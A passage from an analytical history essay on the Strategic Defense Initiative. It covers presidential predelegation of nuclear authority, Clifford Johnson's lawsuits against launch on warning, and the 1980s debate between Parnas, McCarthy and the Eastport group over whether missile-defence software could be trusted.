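The senators' questions also combined two problems that have different solutions: whether any person can judge an attack in the time available, and whether that person can be the president. A defence might allow enough time for an officer on duty but not for the White House. Cooper could have conceded that a president would probably have to delegate the decision, then argued that a human would still make it. That would have raised the awkward question of who else might hold such authority, but it would at least have addressed what the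 senators asked.

### Cooper's own doubts

Cooper was defending a programme he didn't believe in. He thought SDI's technologies "were not going to be successful in my lifetime", as he told Roland and Shiman, so he moved as many as he could from DARPA to the new organization. His boss Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, also opposed SDI and feared that it would take money from better programmes. The White House sensed this resistance and made SDI independent so that the rest of the Pentagon couldn't stifle it.

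Cooper's scepticism came from long experience. In the 1960s he consulted for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on how radar could tell warheads from decoys as they fell into the atmosphere, then worked on high-energy lasers. Some people at the time hoped to build a giant laser to shoot down ballistic missiles, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each proposed a major programme. Cooper recalled "probably too much optimism" in *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (Norberg, 1993).

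A later interview, DARPA's *Dr. Robert Cooper* (2007), describes the months around Reagan's speech. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, had commissioned a study of whether missile defence was feasible, and Cooper had helped to pay for it. The results were clearly negative, because the technology would need many years before it could cope with anything like the Soviet arsenal. After Reagan's announcement, the study "disappeared in a flash of smoke" and Keyworth's office became wildly enthusiastic. Cooper spent the next two or three months discussing the problem with Weinberger, and believed Weinberger understood that a defence on that scale might take decades.

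Cooper told this story 24 years later, when SDI had clearly not produced a shield, so hindsight may have influenced his account. But the account fits other evidence. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* reports that the White House kept Keyworth out of the planning until five days before the speech. Keyworth later spoke with relish of the bureaucracy's "surprise, if not shock, at this demonstration of top-down leadership".

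This background helps explain the word "hypothetical". If Cooper thought a working defence was decades away, he may have seen little point in discussing how quickly somebody could reach the president. Telling the senators how far off it was might have reassured them, but he could hardly do so in public without undercutting Reagan's promise.

Cooper doubted that the weapons would work, which is a separate question from whether a computer should be allowed to fire them, so his doubts don't show that he agreed with Tsongas and Biden. He was enthusiastic about military artificial intelligence. He had insisted on selling Strategic Computing through its military applications because he expected generals and members of Congress to be more willing to pay for a machine that helped a pilot hit a target than for better microchips. He also came to think well of SDI's political effect. In the 2007 interview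 he credited the Reagan military build-up, including its high-technology programmes, with driving the Soviet Union into bankruptcy.

### What critics made of the exchange

Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed handing such decisions to machines, took the hearing as a warning about Strategic Computing. According to Roland and Shiman, if Biden didn't want Cooper in charge of SDI, the group's members didn't want him in charge of Strategic Computing either. They had been fairly comfortable with Robert Kahn, the DARPA computer scientist who conceived the programme, because he stressed basic technology and was vague about its uses. Cooper was much more specific about the uses and openly keen on Reagan's military build-up.

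The critics had reason to connect the two programmes, since DARPA itself had named missile defence as a place where automation would probably have to take over. But the hearing was poor evidence of what Strategic Computing was building, because none of its three main applications involved shooting at ballistic missiles. Concern about Strategic Computing faded as the two programmes diverged. Roland and Shiman found that the group's opposition improved Strategic Computing's credibility inside the Pentagon, so the protests may even have helped it for a while.

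Within about a year, critics were putting more weight on whether anyone could trust the software, a question Tsongas and Biden had not pressed. Jon Jacky addressed it in The Atlantic in June 1985, in what he believes was the first article in a popular publication to explain that computing would be a serious problem for SDI. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, his later collection of these writings, also includes a 1987 chapter on Strategic Computing that sets out the case against the programme and what he calls the "blustering responses" of its defenders in the Defense Department.

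## Could a president be left out, in law and in practice?

The answer to the senators' question about the president depends on whether the weapons are for defence or nuclear retaliation. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower let officers fire nuclear air-defence weapons without asking anyone, so letting an officer fire non-nuclear interceptors would not be new. The order to retaliate belongs to the president alone, but Eisenhower and his two successors arranged for senior commanders to give it if they couldn't reach the White House. All these arrangements passed the decision to another person, which doesn't settle whether a president may leave it to a computer. A Stanford computer manager took that question to court in the 1980s, but judges dismissed both of his lawsuits without answering it.

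### Who may give the order

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. The government treats sole authority over nuclear weapons as part of the president's role as commander in chief. The president may consult military advisers but does not need their agreement, or that of Congress, to order the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). The advisers must then pass on the order and carry it out.

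The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that if sensors reported an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and others. Its 2026 *Defense Primer* says that, by some estimates, the network supporting the president's authority consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The conference and the network are meant to get a decision from a president who is alive, within reach and has a few minutes to think.

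Constitutional lawyers argue about how far the president's authority extends. In *Presidential First Use Is Unlawful* (1984), the Federation of American Scientists, which works on arms control, accepted that a president must be able to answer a nuclear attack alone, because there would often be no time to consult anyone. But it saw no such urgency in a decision to use nuclear weapons first. Lawyers then disagreed over a proposed law that would ban first use unless a committee of Congress lifted the ban. Allan Ides, a law professor, thought the law constitutional (Federation of American Scientists, 1986). Another professor, John Norton Moore, thought it interfered with the commander in chief's authority over weapons already in his hands.

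Launching on warning is hard to classify in this debate because a president giving the order can't be sure the warning is true. A launch on a true warning is retaliation, which almost everyone agrees a president may order alone, but a launch on a false one is first use.

Defensive fire has attracted much less legal argument. No commander in chief can personally order every shot in a war, so the power to command must include some power to delegate. Northern Command, the military headquarters for defending American territory, is responsible for the interceptors in Alaska and California. Admiral Timothy Keating, who once led it, told reporters that he was ultimately responsible for missile defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He was describing who was in charge, as his planners were still working out the procedures, from setting alert levels to firing at a surprise attack. In October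 2023 the brigade that operates the interceptors also came under Northern Command.

The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* reports that when North Korea fired seven missiles in July 2009, the Pentagon had a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile headed for the United States, but not against one headed elsewhere. The secretary of defense and his commanders had to discuss those other cases after the missiles had flown.

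### What presidents delegated during the Cold War

The closest precedent for giving a commander authority to use a missile defence is the American air defence against Soviet bombers in the 1950s. Antiaircraft weapons were inaccurate, so the military gave them nuclear warheads, which could destroy a bomber with a near miss. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, warned Eisenhower that there would be little or no time to obtain his permission after radars detected bombers. The panel wanted "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a collection of declassified documents. Eisenhower signed such an authorisation on 18 April 1956. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

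General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, told U.S. News & World Report in September 1957 that he needed the president's permission but already had it for any weapon "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". He said he wouldn't have to wire Washington, although he expected to be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

In 1988 Pentagon officials described to The Christian Science Monitor a similar delegation to SDI's commander in a crisis. But a bomber took hours to reach its target, so Partridge's officers could watch a radar track develop and phone someone about it. SDI's commander would have had 28 seconds. Killian's panel had shown that the time was too short for the president, but not that it was too short for anyone else.

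Eisenhower was willing to delegate more where a mistake would do less harm. He considered advance authority to use nuclear weapons against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter", according to a second set of documents from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, wrote that the rules then in force let commanders use nuclear weapons without consulting the president only against threatening targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or submarines about to launch missiles.

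By that reasoning, a non-nuclear interceptor ought to be an even easier case. But the bombers would have been on their way to America, whereas a boost-phase interceptor may hit a missile above the country that launched it, before anyone knows where it is going. A commander who shot down a foreign space launch this way could hardly justify it by saying the rocket had come too close.

The rules for retaliation were much tighter. According to a 1959 memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, commanders could act on their own only if matters were too urgent for the president or a stand-in to make "a specific decision". They had to make every effort to consult the president that they could without endangering their command. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command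 was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces overseas, commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against Soviet territory.

Even so, Eisenhower's instructions gave commanders a great deal of power. They generally did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the general in command could have started a nuclear war in Europe without hearing from the president.

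Eisenhower knew the risks and went over the wording himself. He didn't want commanders to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top officers to read the instructions. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a stand-in. President John F. Kennedy tacitly kept the arrangement. President Johnson approved essentially the same instructions in March 1964, then denied during that year's election campaign that any such authority existed. Officials released the text in 2001 but withheld parts of it, apparently because the Pentagon said those parts related to current war plans.

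These documents show what three presidents believed they could do, but no court has tested that belief. They also show that later officials can lose track of what an earlier authorisation involves. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, senior Pentagon officials wanted to answer any bomber attack with conventional weapons only, but didn't realise how far the air-defence plans depended on nuclear ones.

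### How a president drops out in practice

The most obvious way a president could be left out is through lack of time. In SDI's 28 seconds, an aide could hardly find the president, let alone explain what the sensors had detected. There is usually more time to decide on retaliation, but an attack by a submarine near the coast would remove most of it. John Penrose, a government lawyer, told the federal appeals court in San Francisco, the Ninth Circuit (1985), that a missile from a submarine off Washington would land in three minutes, and that a year later the time might be 90 seconds. Penrose was arguing a case and gave no source for the figures, but the shortage of time is a real problem.

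Delegating authority during a crisis removes the president only from the last step. The president still knows why tension is high, chooses to trust a particular commander and can withdraw the authority the next day. But this kind of delegation doesn't help against a surprise attack in peacetime. To prepare for one, a president would have to delegate permanently, as Eisenhower did for air defence, or accept that the attack might get past the boost-phase layer.

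A system switched on beforehand can leave out everyone, including the president, who may be asleep when it fires. A designer could give a watch officer the power to stop it, but inaction would then count as permission to fire, even if the officer was only trying to work out what was happening.

Leaving the president out is a serious option for defensive weapons, since a mistaken salvo usually does much less harm than a missed attack. For retaliation, critics feared that launching on warning would also remove the president from the decision. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* said such a system would leave the decision to launch entirely to machines, but added that the most commonly considered version would let the president or a proxy say yes or no. That answer can be a real decision if the president has time to ask how reliable the warning is and may refuse, but it becomes a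 formality if the only facts available come from the computers that recommend firing.

The president may also die in the attack. This matters little for boost-phase defence, because the missiles it is meant to stop haven't landed yet, although an earlier missile from a submarine might have. For retaliation, it is the best argument for predelegation. If only one person could order a strike, an enemy could hope to prevent it by killing that person. But a commander who can't reach the president doesn't know whether the president is dead or the telephone line has failed, and so might retaliate while the president is still alive. Eisenhower's requirement to make every effort to reach the president reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, since the commander is also supposed to act before losing the ability to retaliate.

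### The lawsuits against launching on warning

Launching on warning became an option in American war plans during the Cold War and remained one. William Odom, an Army officer on President Jimmy Carter's White House staff, advised cancelling it, with no effect. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president expressed concern about such a fast response, but neither changed the posture in office, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

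Clifford Johnson, a Londoner who managed computers at Stanford University, asked the courts to declare it unconstitutional. The arrival of American cruise missiles in Britain prompted him to sue Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger on 29 February 1984, two months before the Senate hearing. He filed the complaint himself, with advice and support from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

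The main part of Johnson's complaint appeared in an online digest on computer risks (Moore and Horning, 1985). He defined launch-on-warning capability as any procedures under which the United States might fire nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. He argued that the response time was too short for "competent judgment by the President or by his agents", so the system was essentially autonomous and there was a substantial probability that a computer-related error would start a nuclear war. He concluded that, because of this probability, Congress lost its power to declare war and the president lost the ability to command the armed forces.

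The weakest step in Johnson's argument is the inference that a very short time to decide leaves no human judgement at all. A president who has four minutes may decide badly, but he or she is still making a decision. To show otherwise, Johnson would have needed to know the actual procedures, which were secret. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, later told the appeals court that he didn't intend to call military witnesses about their orders and would rely on public knowledge.

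A district judge dismissed the suit in July 1984 because it raised a political question, which in American law means one the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Brisson appealed, and three judges heard the case in July 1985.

The hearing was supposed to be about whether a court could take the case, but the judges soon turned to the substance. One judge put Johnson's theory more sharply than Brisson had, saying that the United States could commit an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone", because a computer would decide whether to strike. Penrose, who represented Weinberger, didn't try to defend the policy. He said the issue was whether a court should be considering it at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", a pro-slavery ruling of 1857. He argued that Congress had approved any such capability by paying for it. A judge answered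 that appropriating money doesn't amount to approval.

Brisson narrowed the case by conceding that Congress could remove the objection about declaring war if it approved the policy of launching on warning. Congressional approval could not remove the other objection, that the president was handing his own discretion to a computer. Johnson's most interesting claim was therefore about the limits of what a president may delegate.

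She also left missile defence out of the suit. When a judge asked whether it mattered that a missile was designed to intercept rather than to hit a hostile country, she said that it did, and that the suit did not cover Star Wars. Later a judge asked Penrose to imagine foreign bombers over American soil at about the time of Pearl Harbor, and whether Congress would have to meet before the president could send up interceptors. Penrose said no. Few would dispute that, and it suggests why Johnson's constitutional argument would have been much harder to make against a defensive system.

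The appeals court upheld the dismissal that November, but for a different reason. It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a policy of launching on warning, and federal courts can't give advisory opinions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). Brisson had struggled with this point at the hearing. Asked whether the capability existed then, she first replied that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible", then said that it did exist and that the complaint might need amending.

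Johnson sued again, and a San Francisco law firm represented him on appeal. He now argued that "error-prone" computers made it more likely that missiles would launch before a person had positively identified an attack. He said this threatened his life and property without due process and usurped the powers of Congress and the president. The district court again called the case a political question and dismissed it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* (1988), three other judges upheld the dismissal on the ground that Johnson lacked standing, the right to bring the case.

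To have standing, a person needs an actual injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably put right. Judge Beezer wrote for the court that the effects of nuclear strategy were uncertain and that any inferences about them were "at best, speculative". Johnson also faced the same danger as everyone else. His knowledge of computers gave him an interest in the problem but no personal stake in the outcome. Beezer thought such complaints belonged with the elected branches. Because the court found no standing, it did not decide whether launching on warning was a political question or whether the policy was constitutional.

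It's hard to see who could have met these tests. Before a launch, the procedures are secret and the harm is speculative. After a launch, there may be no court left to hear the case. When the Marshall Islands sued over American nuclear disarmament obligations, a 2015 ruling in the case cited Johnson's defeat, according to Syfert, a database of court decisions. The islands lost their appeal in 2017, partly on standing and partly on political-question grounds, according to Justia's *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017). A legal requirement for human control of these weapons is therefore much more likely to come from Congress than from a judge.

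### If a president approves the rule, who decides?

Suppose a president signs a rule that the defence should fire if four missiles rise from a hostile country within one minute. A year later, sensors report four missiles and the computers fire. The judge who restated Johnson's theory in 1985 said that nobody would have made a decision, but then added that adopting such a system was "in itself a decision to engage in nuclear combat" if certain things happened.

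There is a good case that the president decided. People often make binding decisions by leaving instructions for events they won't witness, as in a will. Eisenhower's instructions ran to 23 pages, and he had them revised repeatedly for more than a year, so he gave the matter far more thought than he could have during an attack. A president who can question scientists and lawyers in peacetime may well choose better than one an aide has just woken. It is also clear whom to blame, because a person, not the computer, chose the number four.

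The objection is that nobody judged whether this particular alarm was real. Eisenhower wrote his instructions for human commanders, who had to judge whether an assault was "major" and whether there was clearly no time for the president to decide, and who could refuse to believe the report. A programmer has to replace "attack" with something that sensors can measure, such as the number, brightness and position of flames. Those measurements may nearly always match what the president had in mind. But if four research rockets produce the same readings, the defence will fire even though the president would have wanted it to hold fire.

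That seems to me a serious problem for the claim that the rule expresses the president's intent.

A human subordinate can misread instructions too, but can also hesitate, ask a question or notice that the launch site is a spaceport. In the Cold War precedents, presidents delegated the decision to human subordinates, so those precedents support automation less than they appear to.

A president's rule can also outlast the circumstances it was written for. A president who switches on the defence for one night of a crisis, after hearing which missile units have moved, knows roughly what four launches would mean that night. But a successor who inherits the rule and never reads it has not made a decision, even if the signature is still valid. Kennedy only tacitly reaffirmed Eisenhower's instructions, and a computer would have kept applying them in the same way.

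The two answers are compatible because they concern different decisions. The president decided on a policy and is responsible for it, but nobody decided that this launch was an attack. A government might reasonably accept this for non-nuclear interceptors, provided that the president's approval is recent, covers a limited period and leaves someone able to cancel it. It is much harder to accept for nuclear retaliation, because the main reason to reserve that order for one elected person is to have that person judge, at the time, whether to retaliate.

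## Why did computer scientists object, and what did supporters reply?

Computer scientists who opposed SDI argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust its software. The programs would have to work in their first wartime use, against an enemy trying to defeat them. Engineers could neither test them realistically beforehand nor repair them during the attack. Supporters replied that no principle of computer science ruled such programs out, and that a simpler design would let engineers test the defence in pieces. Both sides expected the finished software to contain errors.

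Much of the opposition came through Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had advised Clifford Johnson on his first lawsuit. Its founders worried about the role of computers in nuclear war, and the group incorporated in March 1983, the month of Reagan's speech. Jacky's Atlantic article, *The "Star Wars" Defense Won't Compute*, appeared in June 1985. Later that month a member of the Pentagon's advisory panel on SDI computing resigned over the same problem.

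### Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, who taught at the University of Victoria in Canada, was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military because he held secret clearances, consulted for the US Navy and had helped to develop the battle software for its A-7 fighter-bomber, as Mohr (1985) reported in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. The SDI Organization had offered him $1,000 a day to sit on a nine-member panel about computing for battle management. He attended the first meeting, then resigned on 28 June 1985 after thinking the problem over. He told Mohr the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it".

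Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter, and Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, reprinted them that December as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He began by asking why software is so much less reliable than other engineering products. Traditional engineers mostly work with quantities that vary smoothly. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, so a few tests reveal a lot about the cases in between. They reveal less about software, because a tiny change in the input can send a program down a completely different path.

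It is impossible to test every path through a large program. A program with just 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ combinations, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. Computer hardware also has a huge number of possible states, but unlike most software, it is built from many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each type of circuit completely.

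Programmers make software reliable by trial and error. They release a program when new errors turn up rarely enough to satisfy their managers, then fix the remaining errors as users run into them. The armed forces did this too. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix errors, and Parnas had heard of debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

SDI would have blocked this process in several ways. Programmers have to rely on assumptions about the target when they decide how often the software should take a measurement and what it should filter out as noise, and the Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Nobody could stage a realistic test. The battle would be over too soon for anyone to correct a program, and Parnas saw "little possibility of human intervention" during it. The computers would also have to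 meet strict deadlines, even though nobody could predict how many targets they would face or which satellites would still be working.

Engineers can sometimes write software that keeps working when parts of the system fail. But Parnas had seen this succeed only when the failures were rare, independent of one another and predictable from experience, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. SDI met none of those conditions.

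Parnas then went through the proposed remedies. The Navy had asked him in 1977 to rebuild one of its real-time programs with the best academic methods. He expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. The methods had reduced errors without eliminating them. They worked best for people who had built similar systems before, and nobody had built one like the proposed missile defence. Parnas expected little from rule-based expert systems, partly because he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. He thought automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a description, was just a new name for better programming languages. Mathematical proofs of correctness existed only for programs of well under 500 lines.

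He concluded that the software might conceivably work, but that nobody could know beforehand whether it would. Some of his allies went further. Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, thought reliable software for missile defence might be impossible, and Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist, told the journal Science that software problems would "doom it to failure". An assistant professor at Berkeley circulated a petition, the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, that called the programme technically dubious and politically unwise. Combining the two objections made it easier for supporters to treat the technical argument as politics.

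### What a person at the controls could fix

The software could fail by missing a real attack or by firing at something harmless. Parnas concentrated on missed attacks. Edward Wegman, who ran mathematical research at the Office of Naval Research, feared both kinds of failure. He told *Science* in April 1985 that he did not want "a few lines of bad code" to set off a nuclear weapon by mistake. *Star Wars*, a later book chapter about professional responsibility, opens with his remark.

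Requiring a person to approve the release could, at least in principle, prevent the system from firing by mistake, but it could do very little about software that fails during an attack. If the software loses track of half the missiles, human approval doesn't help it find them. The requirement would therefore not have answered Parnas's main objection.

Removing the human would still have mattered a great deal, because in most dangerous systems an operator is the last protection against errors the programmers didn't foresee. NASA's controllers can halt a launch when the computers disagree, and the crew of a nuclear power station can shut down the reactor. A defence that fires by itself depends entirely on what its programmers anticipated years earlier.

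The person approving the release would have depended on the same software. Parnas's list of the functions that SDI's programs had to perform began with warning of an attack and identifying its source and targets. The rule of firing when a fourth missile rises is easy to code, but determining that the sensors have detected four missiles takes a great deal of untested code. An officer with 28 seconds and no independent source of information would mostly have been approving the computer's conclusion. The software problem is still a good reason to have a person approve the release, though that approval would be a limited safeguard.

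### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought the critics were claiming scientific authority for a political position, and he wrote several replies in the second half of 1985. In his July draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that "there is no law of computer science" that makes even the most complex programs impossible to verify. He argued that nobody knew what the software had to do because nobody had designed the defence yet, so the popular estimate of ten million instructions was as good or bad as any other number.

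McCarthy was right that no such law exists. This is a fair answer to Ralston and others who spoke of inherent limits, but a weaker one to Parnas, who had argued from experience and from particular features of missile defence. McCarthy treated the missing design as a reason to withhold judgement, but Parnas held that the Soviets had some of the missing information, which American design work could not supply.

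McCarthy proposed two ways to check a program that nobody can try out in battle. Engineers could simulate attacks more demanding than any real one, and they could prove parts of the program correct and have a computer check the proofs. He pointed out that many programs already contain sections that handle emergencies too dangerous to stage.

McCarthy's favourite example was the telephone network. In a letter dated 31 July, he wrote that AT&T's electronic switching program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and had worked well from the start (McCarthy, 1985). The July draft had put the same program at about ten million instructions, so the comparison was imprecise.

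Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories used the telephone analogy before Congress that December. According to a newspaper report, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, Parnas objected that the telephone system had been in heavy use for years and did not face an enemy trying to make it fail. Engineers can also install telephone switches a few at a time and learn from each one.

McCarthy's most important point was one sentence in the July draft: "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." A Soviet planner who expects an unknown share of the missiles to fail might decide not to attack, even if the American software is full of errors. McCarthy also noted that the Soviets would have to worry about software too, because their decoys would depend on computer programs that were hard to debug.

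Parnas could accept this without weakening his argument much. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he took the goal to be the one Reagan had set, which was to end the fear of nuclear weapons. A defence that nobody trusted couldn't do that, because the country would still have to rely on the threat of retaliation. The two men were measuring the software against different goals, and the administration encouraged the confusion by promising both. In October 1985 James Ionson, the SDI Organization's director of science and technology, predicted an 85 percent chance that the defence could stop all but one Soviet missile, according to The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

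McCarthy's argument about deterrence also applies only to errors that let missiles through. Those errors may never matter if doubt about the defence keeps the Soviet Union from attacking. But the defence could also fire at a satellite launch by mistake, and deterrence doesn't help there because the damage is done in peacetime, when there is no attack to deter. The argument therefore doesn't support automatic release.

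His tone hardened over the summer. The August *Statement on SDI* (1985) said that critics had exaggerated the relevance of their expertise "in order to support the anti-SDI cause". Parnas wrote that every member of the advisory panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that colleagues had told him they knew the software couldn't be built but wanted the money for good research. Both accusations may have been true of some people, but that does little to settle whether the software could be built.

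More usefully, McCarthy proposed in another *Statement on SDI* (December 1985) surveying large military, space and commercial systems to find out how many failures, delays and cost overruns came from software. He expected hardware to cause most of them, which would leave room to spend more on software, but he admitted that he got this impression from newspapers. No one on either side seemed to have done the survey.

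### The Eastport group's alternative

The panel that Parnas left became known as the Eastport group. It met for 17 days over the summer and reported in December 1985. Its main conclusion, which contradicted Parnas, was that the necessary computers and software were within reach of technology that could be developed "within the next several years".

In the rest of *Summer Study 1985* (1985), however, the Eastport Study Group agreed with Parnas that the software would inevitably contain errors, that nobody could test the system at full scale short of war, and that neither artificial intelligence, automatic programming nor mathematical proof would solve the problem alone. The group considered most of the proposed designs infeasible, including the one in the Pentagon's own earlier study. The contractors had chosen sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add at the end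 for less than five percent of the total cost. The group wanted engineers to design the weapons around software that people could write and test.

The Eastport group wanted the parts of the defence to depend less on one another. In a tightly coordinated defence, every satellite works from the same constantly updated list of targets, so that no two fire at the same missile. This saves interceptors, but it requires a huge shared database that must stay consistent while satellites are moving, failing and perhaps under attack. The Eastport group proposed small battle groups of satellites that operate mostly independently. Two battle groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the Eastport group estimated that tight coordination of this kind improved performance by only about 20 percent. If performance rises in proportion to the number of interceptors, a government could make up the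 loss by buying roughly a fifth more.

Loose coordination also helps with testing. The United States has never fired all its nuclear missiles at once, but it trusts them because each one operates independently. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent to hit in a war. The Eastport group wanted the parts of the defence to be similarly independent, so that engineers could test one battle group and use the results to estimate how the whole system would perform. It also recommended large simulations by independent teams, and test runs that fed artificial data to satellites already in orbit.

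Dividing the defence into separate battle groups was a serious answer to the objection that nobody could test the software, and the best that supporters gave, but it works only if the groups fail independently. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about ten groups will fail, and the chance of losing 20 or more is roughly 0.2 percent. If all 100 run the same program and one flaw can disable it, the average is still 90 working groups, but there is a one-in-ten chance that every group fails at once, leaving the country with no defence.

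Separate hardware doesn't prevent a shared error, and an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one battle group can probably use it to fool them all. The Eastport group did call for a system with plenty of redundancy whose parts check one another. The whole proposal depends on how independent this would have made the failures, which nobody had measured.

To make the software easier to trust, the design let the machines act more independently of human control once the battle began. The group still wanted tight coordination for a few functions, including central command authority, and an order to start firing is a short message that every satellite can receive. But battle groups that can fight without instructions from the centre can also keep fighting when communications fail, even when someone is trying to stop them.

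The group was fairly relaxed about the release decision. It noted that using SDI's sensors for warning did not imply an automatic response and could give people more time to decide. It thought that controlling nuclear forces required human intervention, but that a purely defensive force might need less control.

### At MIT and in the Senate

The two sides debated publicly that autumn at MIT, where the Boston chapter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility held an event on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and critic of his own field, argued that nobody could, while Charles Seitz of Caltech and Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport group, disagreed. Some of the audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, mentioned in his introduction that planners wanted a "consistent distributed database"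 of missile tracks.

Bowyer reports in *Video Review* that Weizenbaum said nobody could write software for a system whose requirements could not be known in advance. Seitz described the hierarchy of battle groups and argued that feasibility depended far more on the overall design than on programming technique. Cohen suggested that the software's size might even become an asset. He cited the space shuttle's software as an example of a large, complex system that worked. Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch up to the last second, but the president cannot ask the Soviet Union to delay a nuclear war.

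In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) used recordings of the debate to teach students about software that lives depend on. He compared SDI with a chess program, telephone switching, the space shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet, using six properties that make software hard to design and test, such as strict deadlines and an intelligent opponent. Only SDI had all six. The fighter jet came closest, but pilots can fly a new jet many times and engineers can fix what goes wrong.

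Bowyer thought Parnas was essentially right, and summed up the evening as one side saying "We can't test it" and the other replying "We can build it". That seems a fair summary of the debate but a little hard on the Eastport group, whose written report discusses testing at length. The report's weakness is its assumption that failures are independent.

A few days later, on 30 October 1985, three leading computer scientists testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. They disputed the critics' claim that so complex a defence would inevitably suffer software errors, including an accidental firing that might lead to full-scale nuclear war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Limits 'Star Wars,' Pentagon Says* (1985). Unlike McCarthy, they addressed accidental firing, the more dangerous kind of failure.

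They may not have changed anyone's mind. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, John Warner, said that the goal of eliminating the threat of nuclear missiles was impossible and had damaged the programme's credibility in Congress. McCarthy's July draft has Warner's Senate address at the end, so McCarthy had presumably hoped to persuade him.

The SDI Organization's position was more modest than its defenders' testimony. Commander James Offutt, who helped to run its battle-management work, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. He thought research would produce better ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. The dispute continued in the journals. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz (1986) accused Lin and Parnas of each pursuing "his own crusade", and insisted that the Eastport group had dealt only with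 technical and management questions and had no mandate to propose national policy.

### The 1988 assessment

When Congress funded SDI for 1986, it told its own advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine whether the programme could meet its software requirements. The Office put Parnas and Seitz on the same advisory panel but took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

The Office's view was much closer to Parnas's. It thought there might always be unanswerable questions about the software's dependability. It also saw a significant probability, "large enough to take seriously", that the defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure, somewhat arbitrarily, as the loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance.

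The Office first noted that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. This weakened McCarthy's favourite example, because even if the switching program worked on its first day, it became reliable because of what engineers learned afterwards. The Office then looked for a system that could serve as a model for SDI and found none, since air traffic control, the Navy's Aegis ship defences and Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, all differed from it too much. The United States had written missile-defence software only for the terminal phase. Adding boost-phase interception would make the software more complex and bring in untried technology, and adding midcourse interception would probably make it more complex than any existing system.

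Maintenance was another worry, because the software would have to keep changing as Soviet missiles changed, and every change could introduce a new fatal error. The Office found little sign of progress on methods for preventing such errors, and thought the defence might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests.

SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing was possible. They pointed out that the United States had deployed Minuteman nuclear missiles and Aegis without testing either as a complete system. The Minuteman comparison has the same limits as the Eastport group's example, since one missile's malfunction doesn't normally cause another's. The Heritage Foundation called the Office's findings incorrect.

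The Office gave no figure for the probability of failure, and probably could not have calculated one, so its finding is an expert judgement. But the Office had no stake in the programme and consulted both sides, and its finding put the burden of proof on those who wanted to rely on the software.

### What newer software and AI have changed

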